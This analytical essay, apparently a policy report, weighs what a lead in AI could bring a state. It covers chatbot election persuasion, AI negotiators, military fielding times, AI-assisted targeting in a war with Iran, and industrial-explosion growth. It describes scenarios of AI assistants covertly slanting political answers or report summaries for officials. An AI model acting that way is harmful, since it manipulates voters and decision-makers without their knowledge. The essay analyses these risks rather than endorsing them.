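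Chen and colleagues estimated that persuasion by chatbot cost $48 to $74 per vote, compared with $100 for conventional advertising, but was much harder to scale. They used models from 2024 and early 2025, and newer ones may be more persuasive. A model twice as persuasive would double the last number in the table, while an audience ten times as large would multiply it by ten. *For Digital Mass Persuasion, Exposure Matters More Than Persuasiveness* makes the same argument about online content in general, because the most widely seen content often reaches tens or hundreds of times as many people as typical content, but very persuasive messages are rarely that much more persuasive than average ones.

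### Influence through assistants

A company with a popular AI assistant already has the audience. Suppose that two million adults in the same imaginary country ask an assistant about the election, and that slanted answers persuade one in a hundred of them, with the effect lasting until they vote. At the same turnout, the answers would win 13,000 votes, about nine times as many as the advertising campaign won. These numbers are also invented, but they show how a weak influence can win more votes than a strong one if it reaches enough people.

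Even if every political party could use the same AI model, the company supplying it could favour one side by deciding which positions the model will argue for, as Hackenburg and colleagues point out in their 2026 study of expert persuaders. A government that wanted to influence foreigners this way would need to control the company or secure its cooperation. It would have more opportunity to do so in countries that depend on foreign AI services.

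An obvious slant in an AI assistant would be hard to hide, because anyone can ask it the same question many times and publish the answers. A slant that only certain users saw would be harder to find. Suspicion of bias also makes an assistant less persuasive. In an experiment with 2,144 Americans, ChatGPT argued against economic beliefs that most economists reject (DiGiuseppe and Robison, 2026, *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*). Some participants first read a strong warning that ChatGPT was biased against their party. They argued back more, and the conversation changed their views 28% less. Nearly three quarters of the effect remained, so a company accused of bias could still have considerable influence.

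### Persuading people against their interests

In text conversations, AI has already beaten the best human persuaders researchers have tested. Some people expect much more, such as AI talking an army into surrendering. Weisiger argues that no message, however well worded, could convince policymakers, soldiers or citizens to act against their core interests. He also expects people to resist more if they suspect a message is an enemy's AI propaganda, which would be a particular problem for an occupying power.

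The experiments provide no evidence against his claim about core interests. Researchers asked people for an opinion, a signature or part of a £1 bonus, and effects were smaller when people were choosing a president. DiGiuseppe and Robison's results partly support his second point. People who suspected bias argued back, but many still changed their minds.

However, a state can gain influence without getting anyone to act against a core interest. People often disagree about what their interests are, for example whether an alliance makes their country safer or drags it into wars. The petition experiments also suggest that AI can get people to act on views they already hold. A foreign state might therefore tip a close referendum on hosting its military bases by getting its sympathisers to vote, which would be far easier than persuading a country not to defend itself.

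### Advising and misleading leaders

A state that wants to change another government's policy may need to convince only a few people, but those people know more than most voters and have advisers who can object. In the 2026 comparison with expert persuaders, AI's advantage over people was slightly smaller among participants who knew more about an issue (5.4 points) than among those who knew less (7.0 points). But the participants were members of the public with no staff to check what the AI told them.

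A rival's AI could influence a foreign minister who is unlikely to ask it whether to sign a treaty. The minister's staff might use a foreign company's assistant to summarise reports, and a slanted summary could reach the minister unnoticed. Participants in the 2026 comparison could hardly tell when a persuader was making false claims. Governments can reduce this risk by running an open model on their own computers and comparing its answers with other models' answers.

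The leading state's leaders could also use its best model to work out which foreign factions might make useful allies. Kokotajlo thinks this kind of skill won Cortés his empire. The model's advice would help only if the leaders trusted it enough to follow it.

### What AI negotiators have achieved

Meta showed in 2022 that AI could do well at Diplomacy, a board game in which seven players negotiate private deals that they are free to break. In 40 online games against people, its Cicero system scored more than twice the average and ranked in the top 10% of those who had played more than once. Wongkamjan and colleagues later found that Cicero won mainly through good strategy and was weaker at persuasion and deception.

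Vaccaro and colleagues (2025), in *Advancing AI Negotiations*, ran a much larger tournament. The 253 entrants wrote instructions for AI agents, which then held about 120,000 negotiations with one another over things like a lease, a job or the price of a chair. Friendly agents reached more agreements but got less out of each one, while dominant agents got more. All the agents used the same small model, so the results don't measure how much a better model would help.

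In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), AI agents bought and sold the belongings of 69 employees. In some versions of the market, half the participants had Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's leading model, and the rest had its smallest, Haiku 4.5. Opus sold the same item for $2.68 more and paid $2.45 less when buying, while the median price was $12. People with the weaker model did not rate their deals as less fair. The experiment compared a large model with a small one, so a lead of a few months might give a smaller advantage.

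*When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026) compared nine models as buyers and sellers in supply chains. More capable models made deals worth more in total, but they did not reliably take a larger share when they faced another company's model. In *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy* (2026), Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues told AI agents what the other side wanted. The agents understood this but did not reliably use it to get better deals. If that is also true of newer models, a state with excellent intelligence on what a rival wants might gain little by giving it to an AI negotiator.

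### What a better negotiator can gain

Suppose the leading state wants to rent a naval base from a neighbour. The neighbour won't accept less than $200 million a year because the base would make it a target. The leading state won't pay more than $500 million because it could build a base elsewhere for that. Two equally good negotiators might settle on $350 million. A perfect negotiator could get the price down to $200 million, saving the leading state $150 million a year, but no lower.

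If another country offers the neighbour $450 million for the same base, the neighbour has a better outside option (what it can get without this deal). Equally good negotiators might now settle on $475 million, and a perfect negotiator could lower that price by only $25 million. If the neighbour refuses to host foreign forces at any price, even a perfect negotiator gains nothing.

A better negotiator can achieve more when the other side is unsure of its own position. It might convince the neighbour that the rival offer will fall through, or find something else the neighbour wants that the leading state can easily provide, such as access to computing power. The second approach could leave both sides better off.

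The neighbour could also get its own AI adviser. In Project Deal, the average price was $24.18 when Opus sold to Haiku but $18.63 when Opus sold to Opus, although the two averages may cover different items. The neighbour's adviser might not need to be as good as the leading state's, as long as it could recognise a bad offer. A government can also have its officials check each proposal before agreeing to it, which Anthropic's employees could not do once their agents started trading.

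## From AI capability to fielded forces

A state with a better AI model can use it for hacking, intelligence or negotiation without building much. To win battles, the state usually also needs fielded forces, meaning weapons and units that are supplied, staffed by trained crews and ready to fight. If AI designs a better missile, people still have to test it, pay for it, manufacture it and learn to use it.

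Large American weapons programmes take more than a decade, on average, to deliver a first usable version. The *Weapon Systems Annual Assessment* (2026) from the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal spending for Congress, covers 104 of the Pentagon's costliest programmes. The 43 major programmes that had delivered a first usable version took an average of 11 years. Another 17 expected to take about 12.4 years, and GAO thinks further delays are likely. At the 11-year average, a programme that started in July 2026 with the best AI of the day would deliver in July 2037.

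### The steps and how long they take

The steps below overlap, so the times do not add up to a total. Most come from recent cases.

| Step | Time | What AI could shorten |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Research and design | Under nine months for Ukraine's Flamingo cruise missile, including its first tests | Most of it |
| Prototype | Up to five years on the Pentagon's fast route | Redesign, but less of the machining and assembly |
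| Testing | 18 months of flights before the first production B-52 gets its new engines | Choosing tests and analysing results |
| Procurement | About two years to get new money through the Pentagon's normal budget process | Paperwork and comparing bids |
| Factory | 6 to 9 months at best in China, two years or more in the West | Planning and layout |
| Components | Four years to build a US synthetic rubber industry in the Second World War | Finding suppliers and substitutes |
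| Production | 10 to 16 months to double drone output after a surge in demand | Scheduling and spotting defects |
| Training | Weeks for a small drone, about a year for Ukraine's first F-16 pilots | Simulators, or weapons that need no pilot |
| Doctrine (how units should fight) | About two years of war before Ukraine created a separate drone force | Wargames and studies of past battles |
| Supply | Years to replace the missiles the United States fired at Iran | Forecasting and transport plans |

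Many programmes start before their technology works. The Pentagon's fast route is meant to produce a working prototype or a fielded weapon within five years, but 18 of the 40 programmes that entered it between 2018 and 2025 did so with immature technology. Eight of those 18 are still on the route, and seven of the eight still need to develop their technology further. The F-15EX, a new version of an old fighter, entered with proven technology and reached full production within five years. GAO reported separately in June 2026 that the army had tried three times in eight years to develop a headset that shows soldiers information about their surroundings, and still had no version ready for operations.

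Cheaper weapons can be fielded much faster. Fire Point, the Ukrainian company that makes the Flamingo, was building about one a day by August 2025. In July 2025 the Pentagon displayed LUCAS, a cheap attack drone modelled on Iran's Shahed, and by December it had a squadron of them in the Middle East. Small drones can also be late, however. In August 2023 the Pentagon announced Replicator, a plan to field thousands of cheap autonomous systems within two years, but it had only hundreds at the deadline.

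The Pentagon now wants a procurement route that would deliver a complete kill chain, the sequence from finding a target to hitting it, within 24 months of a request. According to GAO, the route would use products that companies already sell. A state with an AI lead of a year or two could use such a route, but its lead would end long before an ordinary programme delivered anything.

AI could shorten the steps that consist mostly of thinking and writing. Design tests for the B-52's new engines showed that air was reaching them unevenly, so engineers had to redesign the inlets. A better AI model might have found a good shape in days. But the engineers trusted their computer models of the new inlet partly because wind-tunnel results agreed with them, and the air force still plans 18 months of test flights. AI could also ease staff shortages, which 40 of 48 programmes reported to GAO. One said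 it takes eight months to a year to hire outsiders, get them security clearances and teach them enough about the programme to be useful.

Suppose, using an invented split, that half of an average programme's 132 months goes on design, analysis and paperwork, and the other half on construction and testing. If AI made the first half ten times as fast, the programme would take about 73 months. Even if AI did the first half instantly, construction and testing would still take 66 months. As AI speeds up the first half, the total therefore depends more on construction and testing, which a military could shorten by accepting more risk or running more tests at once.

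### Factories and parts

*How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (Denain and Rivière, 2026), a study for Epoch AI, estimated how fast production could grow if robots suddenly became able to do most manual work. In 2025 the world made about 16 million civilian and military drones, 81,000 four-legged robots and 16,000 humanoids. Drone output had been doubling every 33 months. Humanoid output had been doubling every six months, but from a tiny base, and buyers mostly wanted them for research or marketing.

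A new factory usually takes 10 to 12 months to build in China, or 6 to 9 if money is no object. Tesla's Shanghai plant went from groundbreaking to trial production in eight months. In most Western countries a new factory takes two years or more, but an American car maker can convert an existing one in 6 to 10 months. The United States could make up much of the difference by converting factories, as long as it had suitable ones to spare.

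Denain and Rivière also looked at how much past surges in demand sped up production. A multiplier of 2 means output doubles in a year.

| Product | Yearly multiplier before | Yearly multiplier after |
| --- | --- | --- |
| US fighter planes, Second World War | 1.25 | 2.8 |
| US tanks, Second World War | 2.57 | 4.47 |
| Soviet tanks, Second World War | 1.32 | 1.91 |
| US synthetic rubber, Second World War | about 1.0 | 4.65 |
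| First-person-view drones worldwide, war in Ukraine | 1.11 | 1.32 |
| US and EU artillery shells, war in Ukraine | about 1.0 | 1.7 |

The most comparable cases suggest that a surge in demand raises the yearly multiplier by a factor of 1.4 to 2.2, which would double drone output every 10 to 16 months. This may be optimistic, because production of first-person-view drones, which a pilot steers through a camera, sped up by a factor of only about 1.2. If production of all drones sped up by that factor, output would double about every 20 months. However, Ukraine's production of first-person-view drones started in small workshops and reached more than two million a year without purpose-built factories.

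Shortages of parts can also limit production. A humanoid needs 20 to 40 reducers, precise gears that turn a motor's speed into force at a joint. If every suitable reducer made today went into humanoids, the world could build about 500,000 humanoids a year, roughly 30 times as many as in 2025. The limit for four-legged robots is about 750,000 a year. Drones depend more on propellers, which are much easier to make in larger numbers, and possibly on chips. If the surge in demand came at the end of 2027, Denain and Rivière think the world could be making 100 to 200 million drones and 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year by the end of 2030. The humanoid figure could perhaps reach 5 to 10 million if reducer production grew quickly.

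The study's estimates assume that ordinary human engineers, managers and workers run the expansion. They leave out robots that build more robots, which could make later growth much faster. The study also does not cover explosives or rocket motors, which are needed for missiles but not for delivery drones.

### Updating weapons that already exist

A state can field a new AI capability without manufacturing new weapons if the software improves weapons it already has. For example, if jamming cuts the radio link between a drone and its pilot, new software might let the drone steer itself to the target using its camera. Crews could load such a program onto thousands of drones in the time it would take to plan a new production line.

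A software update can improve a weapon only if the weapon already has the sensors and computing power that the new software needs. No update can give a missile more fuel or a bigger warhead. Some upgrades to the American F-35 fighter need a new onboard computer, and the Pentagon refused delivery of new jets for a year from July 2023 because the software for that computer wasn't ready.

Military software can also take as long to develop as hardware. The Pentagon spent over 13 years and more than $7 billion on a new control system for its GPS satellites, and in late 2025 the air force's head of acquisition recommended cancelling it. The air force is also fitting B-52s with a radar that other aircraft already use. After cost overruns and delays, it dropped five of the 25 planned radar functions. The radar can already perform them, but connecting them to the rest of the aircraft would have taken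 more work. AI that writes and checks code well could be especially useful in such cases, because the hardware already exists.

An update still needs testing, and the risk grows with the number of weapons that receive it, because they all share any flaw in the software. An enemy who discovers such a flaw can exploit it across the whole fleet.

### Frontier models in the war with Iran

The best-documented military use of a frontier model is in the war with Iran, where the US military used Claude inside the Maven targeting system. The Decoder's *US military uses Anthropic's Claude for AI-driven strike planning in Iran war* cites a Washington Post report that the system suggested hundreds of targets, gave their coordinates and ranked them by importance. The Irish broadcaster RTÉ reported that Admiral Brad Cooper, the American commander, said AI could cut work that used to take hours, and sometimes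 days, to seconds, but that people would always make the final decisions about what to shoot.

The United States struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, about ten times as many as it could have before Maven, according to CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*. By 9 April the total had passed 13,000, according to Vision of Humanity's *How AI is rewriting the rules of modern warfare*.

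Much of the increase probably came from older parts of Maven. The project began in 2017, and its image-recognition software labels possible targets in video from drones and satellites. Maven also puts information from many sources on one map. Drew Cukor, who led the project at the start, said that analysts used to spend 97% of their time collecting data. In exercises in 2023 and 2024, before Claude was on classified networks, about 20 soldiers using Maven matched a targeting team of more than 2,000 people from the 2003 invasion of Iraq. An anonymous official told the journalist Katrina Manson that image recognition had made targeting ten times as fast and that language models then multiplied that speed by five, but this is one insider's estimate.

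Claude's first reported use in a major operation, the capture of Maduro, came 14 months after Anthropic and Palantir announced their partnership, even though Maven was already in place. Access to AI for everyday work has spread faster. The Pentagon's GenAI.mil chatbots had almost 1.7 million users by July 2026 (Kelley, 2026, *GenAI.mil records almost 1.7M users, plans new model additions*).

Faster targeting doesn't produce more missiles. The United States fired thousands of long-range precision missiles early in the war, and replacing them will take years, according to CBS News' *Missile crisis*. *Rebuilding U.S. Missile Inventory* (Park, 2026) warns of a "window of vulnerability" until stocks recover. The United States and its partners also fired at least 1,700 Patriot interceptors in five weeks, according to Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Scaling Patriot Production* (2026). On 10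 April, the Pentagon announced a $4.76 billion contract to speed up production. Lockheed Martin delivered 620 of the newest type of interceptor in 2025. At that rate, replacing 1,700 would take almost three years, though some of those fired were probably an older type made by another company.

A force that can pick ten times as many targets a day can empty its stockpiles ten times as fast. That may be worthwhile in a short war decided by the first strikes. In a long war, the gain from faster targeting depends on how quickly factories can replace the missiles, unless AI also helps commanders achieve more with each one.

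### Numbers against quality

The British engineer Frederick Lanchester worked out during the First World War how numbers and quality trade off in a simple model of battle. MacKay (2005), in *Lanchester combat models*, gives the derivation. Suppose a red force has R units and a green force has G, and that each red unit destroys r enemy units per hour while each green unit destroys g. Red then loses units at the rate gG and green at the rate rR:

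dR/dt = −gG and dG/dt = −rR

Dividing one equation by the other and integrating shows that rR² − gG² stays constant throughout the battle. If it is positive, only green can run out of units, so red wins. A force's strength is therefore its effectiveness multiplied by the square of its numbers, so the result is called the square law. Numbers are squared because a larger force fires more shots and also has more units for the enemy to destroy. In MacKay's example, red has twice as many units, but each green unit is three times as effective. Red wins because doubling its numbers quadruples its strength, which outweighs green's threefold advantage in effectiveness.

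Under this law, three times the numbers offset a ninefold edge in quality. The RAND report on four military competitions applies it to the German Me 262 jet fighter of the Second World War, which had an advantage of about nine to one over the American P-51 Mustang. ScienceBlog's account of the report describes a fight between 300 excellent autonomous jets and 950 simpler drones, in which the jets have the same ninefold edge. The jets' strength is 9 × 300², or 810,000, and the drones' is 950², or 902,500, so the drones win with about 300 left.

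The drones could also be cheaper in total. RAND estimates that a piloted Chinese J-20 would cost 4.7 times as much as a robotic fighter similar to the experimental XQ-58 Valkyrie. If the better jets cost as much as a J-20, 950 drones would cost the same as about 202 jets. Autonomous aircraft need no cockpit or pilot training, and a military can store them for years like missiles.

Burdette and colleagues therefore advise the US military to look for ways to use AI that rely on large numbers of weapons. This would reverse a long trend toward more expensive weapons. Norman Augustine, a Pentagon official, found in 1979 that the price of a new fighter had risen about tenfold every 20 years since 1910, according to CSIS's *Updating Augustine's Law*. Under the square law, a fighter that costs ten times as much must be 100 times as effective for a fixed budget to buy an equally strong force.

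But the square law assumes that every unit can locate and fire at any enemy unit. If units meet one at a time, for example in a narrow street, a force's strength grows in proportion to its numbers rather than to their square. The 300 jets would then destroy all 950 drones and lose only about 106 of their own. Real battles fall somewhere between these cases, and supply, surprise and morale also affect them.

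ScienceBlog also reports RAND's suggestion that a ninefold advantage may be about the most that quality can achieve against an advanced opponent. This is weak evidence for a limit on AI because it comes from a comparison of 1945 aircraft. If one side's AI could jam or mislead the other's weapons well enough to make its own forces 100 times as effective, the weaker side would need ten times the numbers. If the weaker side's weapons could not hit anything, it would lose regardless of numbers.

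Under the square law, a software update that made 10,000 existing drones twice as effective would add as much strength as about 4,100 extra drones. A new factory making 1,000 a month would need about four months after opening to supply that many.

### What leads of 6, 24 and 60 months could bring

Suppose AI helps a state design a new attack drone. The state's factory takes 24 months to open and then makes 1,000 drones a month. A rival gets the same design when it catches up in AI, and its factory takes just as long to open and makes drones at the same rate. Neither side loses any drones or expands production. The last two columns of the table are calculated from these invented numbers. The second column gives a rough idea of what else the leader could finish during its lead.

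| Lead | What the leader could have in use before the rival has an equal model | Leader's new drones when the rival's factory opens | Both sides' new drones a year later |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 6 months | Better software for headquarters and existing weapons, plus extra output from existing factories | 6,000 | 18,000 to 12,000 |
| 24 months | New cheap drones and missiles from converted factories, with trained crews | 24,000 | 36,000 to 12,000 |
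| 60 months | An updated fighter based on proven technology, several generations of drones, and units reorganised around them | 60,000 | 72,000 to 12,000 |

With a six-month lead, the leader has only 1.5 times as many of the new drones a year after the rival's factory opens. Under the square law, the rival could offset this advantage by making each of its drones 2.25 times as effective. The six-month lead would therefore be most useful for improving weapons already in service, especially if the leader planned to fight soon.

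With a 24-month lead, the leader has three times as many drones as its rival a year after the rival's factory opens, enough to offset a ninefold rival advantage in quality. With a 60-month lead, it has six times as many. But even 60 months is less than half the time an average major American weapons programme takes, so the leader could not expect to field a completely new submarine or bomber unless AI greatly shortened testing and construction.

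Current leads of roughly four to nine months are close to the first row. Faster AI progress could make the leader's drones far better than the rival's, but would not by itself give the leader more drones.

A six-month lead could disappear before production starts, based on the factory times that Denain and Rivière give. Suppose an American company starts building a factory six months before a Chinese rival, but needs 24 months to finish while the rival needs nine. The Chinese factory would open in month 15, nine months before the American one. If the American company instead converted a car factory in eight months, it would start production seven months before its rival.

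### American and Chinese production

The United States spends more on its armed forces than China does, but it can't quickly turn extra money into missiles. CNAS's *Munitions Procurement and the Fiscal Year 2027 Defense Budget* describes the large increase requested for 2027 as necessary but insufficient to close the gap in munitions. *The Record Budgets and Missing Suppliers Shaping America’s Munitions Ramp* (Andersen, Daniels and colleagues, 2026) points out that deliveries depend on suppliers several levels below the main contractors. If one small company makes a part that every missile needs, a bigger assembly plant won't raise output unless that company can supply more parts. Companies are offering cheaper weapons, but experts interviewed for *There’s no shortcut to replenish US munitions stockpiles* (Novelly and Williams, 2026) said these won't fix the shortage immediately.

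China has a much larger manufacturing base than the United States. It installed about 295,000 industrial robots in 2024, more than half the world's total, while the United States installed about 34,000, according to the International Federation of Robotics. A 2023 US Navy intelligence slide put China's shipbuilding capacity at more than 230 times America's, though most of that capacity serves merchant shipping. Denain and Rivière note that Chinese robot makers, their suppliers and their customers are often in the same industrial areas, which helps them improve designs quickly. Unitree, the largest Chinese maker of four-legged robots, has about 40% of the world market, and Chinese companies' prices are more than 90% lower than those of the American company Boston Dynamics.

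These figures measure industrial potential rather than weapons. The United States still has advantages in some of the most complex weapons, such as nuclear submarines. Lockheed Martin delivered 191 F-35 fighters in 2025, many of them to allies, while outside estimates put Chinese production of the J-20 at about 100 a year. The United States can also buy from allies with strong industries, such as Japan and South Korea, whose shipyards are among the world's largest.

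China's industry could probably make up for slightly weaker AI in a long war of attrition. If American drones were twice as effective, China would need about 41% more drones under the square law. With output doubling every 10 to 16 months, it could increase production by that much in five to eight months. To offset a ninefold advantage in effectiveness, it would have to triple production, which would take 16 to 25 months. Both estimates assume American production stays the same, and China would also have to survive until the extra drones arrived.

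The gap in drone quality may also be smaller than the gap between the two countries' best models. A cheap drone can't carry the computers that a frontier model needs, so it uses much smaller software to recognise a vehicle or follow a road. China could train such software without having the world's best model. An American lead might matter more in designing weapons, planning operations and finding flaws in Chinese networks, which extra drones would do little to protect.

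In a war over Taiwan, China could launch many short-range drones from its own coast, while American forces would have to bring theirs across the Pacific or store them nearby beforehand. But China has not fought a major war since 1979, so its commanders have had little chance to learn how well their units can use what its factories make.

China can also slow American production. It makes about 90% of the world's rare-earth magnets, which are used in missiles, aircraft and drone motors. In 2025 it began restricting exports of some of them. Even if AI planned an American factory perfectly, the factory couldn't build these motors without magnets, and new mines and processing plants take years to open.

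## Whether one economy could outgrow its rivals

Factories need workers, which limits how fast any country can expand production. If robots could build more robots and factories, that limit would disappear, and a country with such robots might grow until no rival came close to its output. Industrialising countries pulled far ahead of the rest after the Industrial Revolution, which historians call the Great Divergence. In January 2026, the White House asked in *Artificial Intelligence and the Great Divergence* whether AI would bring a second one.

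### Three stages of an industrial explosion

Davidson and Hadshar expect an industrial explosion to have three stages in *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), published by Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to very advanced AI. In the first stage, AI directs human workers, who might wear cameras and microphones so that it could advise them as they worked. AI might also reorganise whole factories. In the second, robots and other machines replace manual workers until a network of factories can make everything needed to build more such factories. The third stage is nanotechnology, in which tiny machines build objects almost atom by atom. These machines could copy themselves faster than large ones, just as bacteria multiply faster than larger organisms.

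An industrial explosion would probably start later than an intelligence explosion and run more slowly at first. Once a company has trained a better AI model, it can run millions of copies at once, but making millions of robots takes years even with a perfect design.

Davidson and Hadshar expect the first stage to raise physical output about tenfold, based on three rough guesses. AI advice could make the average manual worker about twice as productive, since studies within firms find that the best workers produce 1.5 to 2 times the average. Better organisation could triple output, because top firms are about three times as productive as the average firm. People who lost office jobs to AI could double the manual workforce. Multiplying these gives 12, which they round to ten.

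These three gains probably overlap. Top firms may be more productive partly because they hire better workers and own better machines, so multiplying the gains together counts some of them twice. Doubling the workforce also wouldn't double factory output without more machines and steel. The first stage could still be very valuable, but a tenfold gain looks too high without a lot of new equipment.

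### How they reach a robot doubling time of about a year

The speed of the second stage depends on how long the stock of robots and other machines takes to double. Davidson and Hadshar estimate this doubling time in two ways, assuming today's physical technology and plenty of cheap AI to run it.

A first estimate of how fast industry could grow comes from comparing what factories produce with what they cost. In 2022, American manufacturers added value equal to about half the value of their physical capital. If they had put all of that added value into new capital, their capital stock would have doubled in about two years. Better management by AI might make this growth two to four times as fast, reducing the doubling time to a year or less.

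The other estimate is of how soon a humanoid robot could pay for itself. An American manual worker earns about $40,000 a year. A robot that worked day and night and matched the most productive people might do six times as much work, worth $240,000 a year. If it cost $100,000, it would pay for itself in five months. But building new factories that fast would be very expensive, which raises the estimate to between one and two years. Removing the cost of human office work from robot production lowers it to about a year.

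The second calculation values the robot's work at today's wages, which would fall if millions of robots were competing for the same jobs. It therefore shows that investors would want to build the first robots, but it is weaker evidence of how fast an economy full of robots could grow. The note's estimates of the first doubling time are also slightly inconsistent, at around a year in the main text and "a few years" at the end of the appendix. The most recent doubling in the number of robots took six years.

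Davidson and Hadshar expect growth to speed up as manufacturers gain experience. From past cost declines in other industries, they estimate that the number of robots would double one to five times before its growth rate doubled. If it took three doublings, a stock that began by doubling every year would grow eightfold in three years, eightfold again in the next 18 months, and eightfold again in the next nine. They suggest that doubling times could eventually fall to weeks or days, since rats can double their numbers in about six weeks and fruit flies in days. These animals show that fast copying is physically possible, but a robot economy would also have to reproduce its chip factories.

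### Testing the estimate against industrial data

In *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, Binder (2026) checks the one-year figure with better data. He combines US government input-output tables, which record what each industry buys from every other, with figures on each industry's equipment. He then calculates how fast the economy could grow if machines did all the work, production methods stayed as they were in 2017, and all output went into further growth.

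He also finds a doubling time of about a year. His more technical *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 1* gives about 15 months if factories keep their present hours and under 11 months if they run around the clock. *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 3* lengthens the second figure to about a year by allowing for the time it takes to build things. Making robots ten times as expensive hardly changes the doubling time, because they would be a small part of total output. Consumption and energy have a larger effect. The economy would double every 20 months if people consumed half of what it produced, and it would take closer to two years than one if it replaced fossil fuels with solar and nuclear power at today's costs.

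These rates apply only to an economy that already concentrates on machinery, metals and construction. The American economy mostly produces consumer goods and services, so it would first have to shift toward those industries. Binder's *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 2* tracks energy output, which is slow to expand and necessary for everything else. Assuming plausible construction delays and savings, energy output takes four to five years to double after full automation. The next doubling takes about half as long.

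Advanced chip production could slow this down further. A reader commenting on the first part argued that it might be the main bottleneck, because it is so complex and takes so long to expand. Binder doubted this but said he had not investigated it in detail.

The larger uncertainty is whether full automation will happen. Binder writes that economists who predict slow growth are implicitly predicting that full automation won't happen, and that they may be right. His calculation is good evidence that steel, energy and machinery would allow very fast growth, but he assumes that the hardest problem, making machines that can do every necessary job, has already been solved.

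### What a lead of months is worth

Suppose two equally large economies go through the same industrial explosion, but one starts some months later. If both double at the same steady rate, the ratio of the leader's output to the follower's stays constant at 2^(lead time / doubling time). The table shows this ratio.

| Lead | Doubling every 24 months | Every 12 months | Every 6 months | Every 3 months |
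| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 4 months | 1.1 | 1.3 | 1.6 | 2.5 |
| 9 months | 1.3 | 1.7 | 2.8 | 8 |
| 24 months | 2 | 4 | 16 | 256 |

If output doubled every year, the recent American lead in AI of roughly four to nine months would therefore give the United States a 1.3- to 1.7-fold advantage in output. But the two economies would not start equal. A rival with twice as many suitable factories would cancel out a 12-month lead, and China already installs far more industrial robots than the United States. In *When will AI transform the physical world?*, a Forethought podcast, Davidson and the philosopher Will MacAskill discuss whether an authoritarian state could lose the race to AGI but still win the industrial one.

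### Davidson's argument for a growing gap

A steady doubling time keeps the ratio between two economies constant. In Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), Davidson argues that growth after AGI would instead be superexponential, meaning that the growth rate itself would keep rising. A country could spend its output on more AI and robot workers, who would produce more output, which would pay for still more workers. He illustrates this with the equation

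Y(t) = Y0/(1 − kY0t)

where Y0 is a country's output at the start, t is the number of years since then, and k sets the speed. The equation follows from assuming that an economy's growth rate is k times its output, or dY/dt = kY². An economy twice as large then grows at twice the percentage rate. In the table, k is 0.01 and the two countries start with outputs of 2 and 1.

| Year | Leader's output | Follower's output | Ratio |
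| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| 20 | 3.3 | 1.25 | 2.7 |
| 40 | 10 | 1.7 | 6 |
| 45 | 20 | 1.8 | 11 |
| 49 | 100 | 2.0 | 51 |

The leader starts out growing 2% a year and the follower 1%. By year 40, the leader is growing 10% a year and the follower 1.7%. The equation gives the leader infinite output in year 50, so it must stop applying before that, once the leader runs short of energy, materials or new ideas.

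The example also leaves out trade. Countries that trade freely can use each other's products to grow, so their growth depends on the size of the whole trading bloc. The United States produces about a quarter of world output, so if it cut itself off, the rest of the world could form a larger bloc and outgrow it. Davidson concludes that a country or bloc needs more than 50% of world output to be sure of outgrowing its rivals.

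He thinks the United States could get there by leading in AI, because Britain's share of world output rose eightfold during the Industrial Revolution. He calculates that a similar rise would give the United States about 70%. A 25% share can't rise eightfold, but multiplying the ratio of US output to the rest of the world's by eight, from one third to eight thirds, gives a share of 73%. The comparison is a stretch, because Britain started small, took generations to grow, and never produced much more than a tenth of the world's output. A bloc is more plausible, since the United States and its allies already produce more than half.

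No country is self-sufficient, however. The most advanced chips need machines that only the Dutch company ASML makes, and the United States would have to rediscover how to build them if it stopped trading. Davidson replies that a sudden break might cut everyone's output to a third, which would leave the leader's share unchanged. The leader could also separate gradually, or threaten to leave to get a trade deal that let it keep pulling ahead. But the damage might not be equal. If a leader with 60% of world output lost four fifths of its production while the others lost half of theirs, its share would fall to 37.5%, and it would no longer be outgrowing them.

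The winners might also turn on each other. If 51 of 100 equal partners can leave the other 49 behind, then 26 of the 51 can later do the same to the remaining 25, so some of the 51 might refuse to join in the first place. Davidson thinks a shared ideology could hold a bloc together and a national government could stop its regions from breaking away. That seems right for a single country, but allies could still fall out, especially if the largest grew much faster than the rest.

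Davidson takes copying more seriously than any of these objections. A leader has to invent new technology, while followers can take its products apart to learn from them and can use any AI services it sells abroad. He concludes that the leading country could probably outgrow the rest of the world, but only if it made a large, coordinated effort to keep its technology from spreading. He thinks the most likely such effort would be for the United States and its allies to extend their chip export controls to hold back authoritarian states.

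### Resources in space and a single company

A country could also outgrow its rivals by taking resources that nobody uses yet. Less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches the earth, so a country that collected most of the rest would have far more energy than everyone else. Davidson does not know whether a country with 60% of world output could take more than 60% of these resources. If it couldn't, expanding into space would not make it dominant.

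Expansion into space could make an existing advantage permanent. Suppose the leader has 90% of world output because its technology is better. Technology eventually reaches its physical limits, and the others would then catch up. But if the leader had already taken 90% of the solar system's resources, its rivals would still produce far less with the same technology. This argument matters only for a country that has already pulled far ahead on Earth, and its rivals would have good reason to stop it from claiming so much.

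Davidson also considers whether a single company could outgrow the world. In his example, the company acquires $1 trillion of factories and machines and has nine months before others match its AI. The rest of the world has about $400 trillion of such capital. To overtake it in that time, the company would have to double its capital every month, reaching $512 trillion. He originally doubted that capital could double that fast just after AGI. He later called it more plausible, because by then the company might have AI far beyond AGI, but he still considers the scenario unlikely.

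### RAND's model of two competing blocs

Sytsma (2026), in *Decisive Economic Advantage*, a RAND report, models a leader and a follower who can copy some of the leader's progress. He tracks three gaps between them, each measured as a logarithm of the ratio between the two. The technology gap, Δx, is how much better the leader's AI is. The deployment gap, Δz, is how much more widely the leader uses AI, and the hardware gap, Δh, is how much more computing infrastructure it has. In simplified form, once the initial head start has faded, the gaps change at these rates:

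- Technology: λxΔx + βΔz
- Deployment: ρΔx + λzΔz
- Hardware: μΔy + λhΔh

Δy is the income gap. Each λ describes how a gap changes by itself. If λ is negative, the gap shrinks as the follower catches up, and if it is positive, the gap reinforces itself. The other coefficients describe how the gaps affect each other. Wide use of AI produces experience that improves it (β), better AI is easier to put to use (ρ), and higher income pays for more hardware (μ). A further term slows deployment if it gets ahead of hardware.

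Income gaps can keep widening in three ways. The simplest is an intelligence explosion, which the model represents as a positive λx. The second is a flywheel, in which use improves the technology and better technology leads to more use. With enough hardware, this happens even if both gaps would shrink by themselves, provided that

βρ > λxλz

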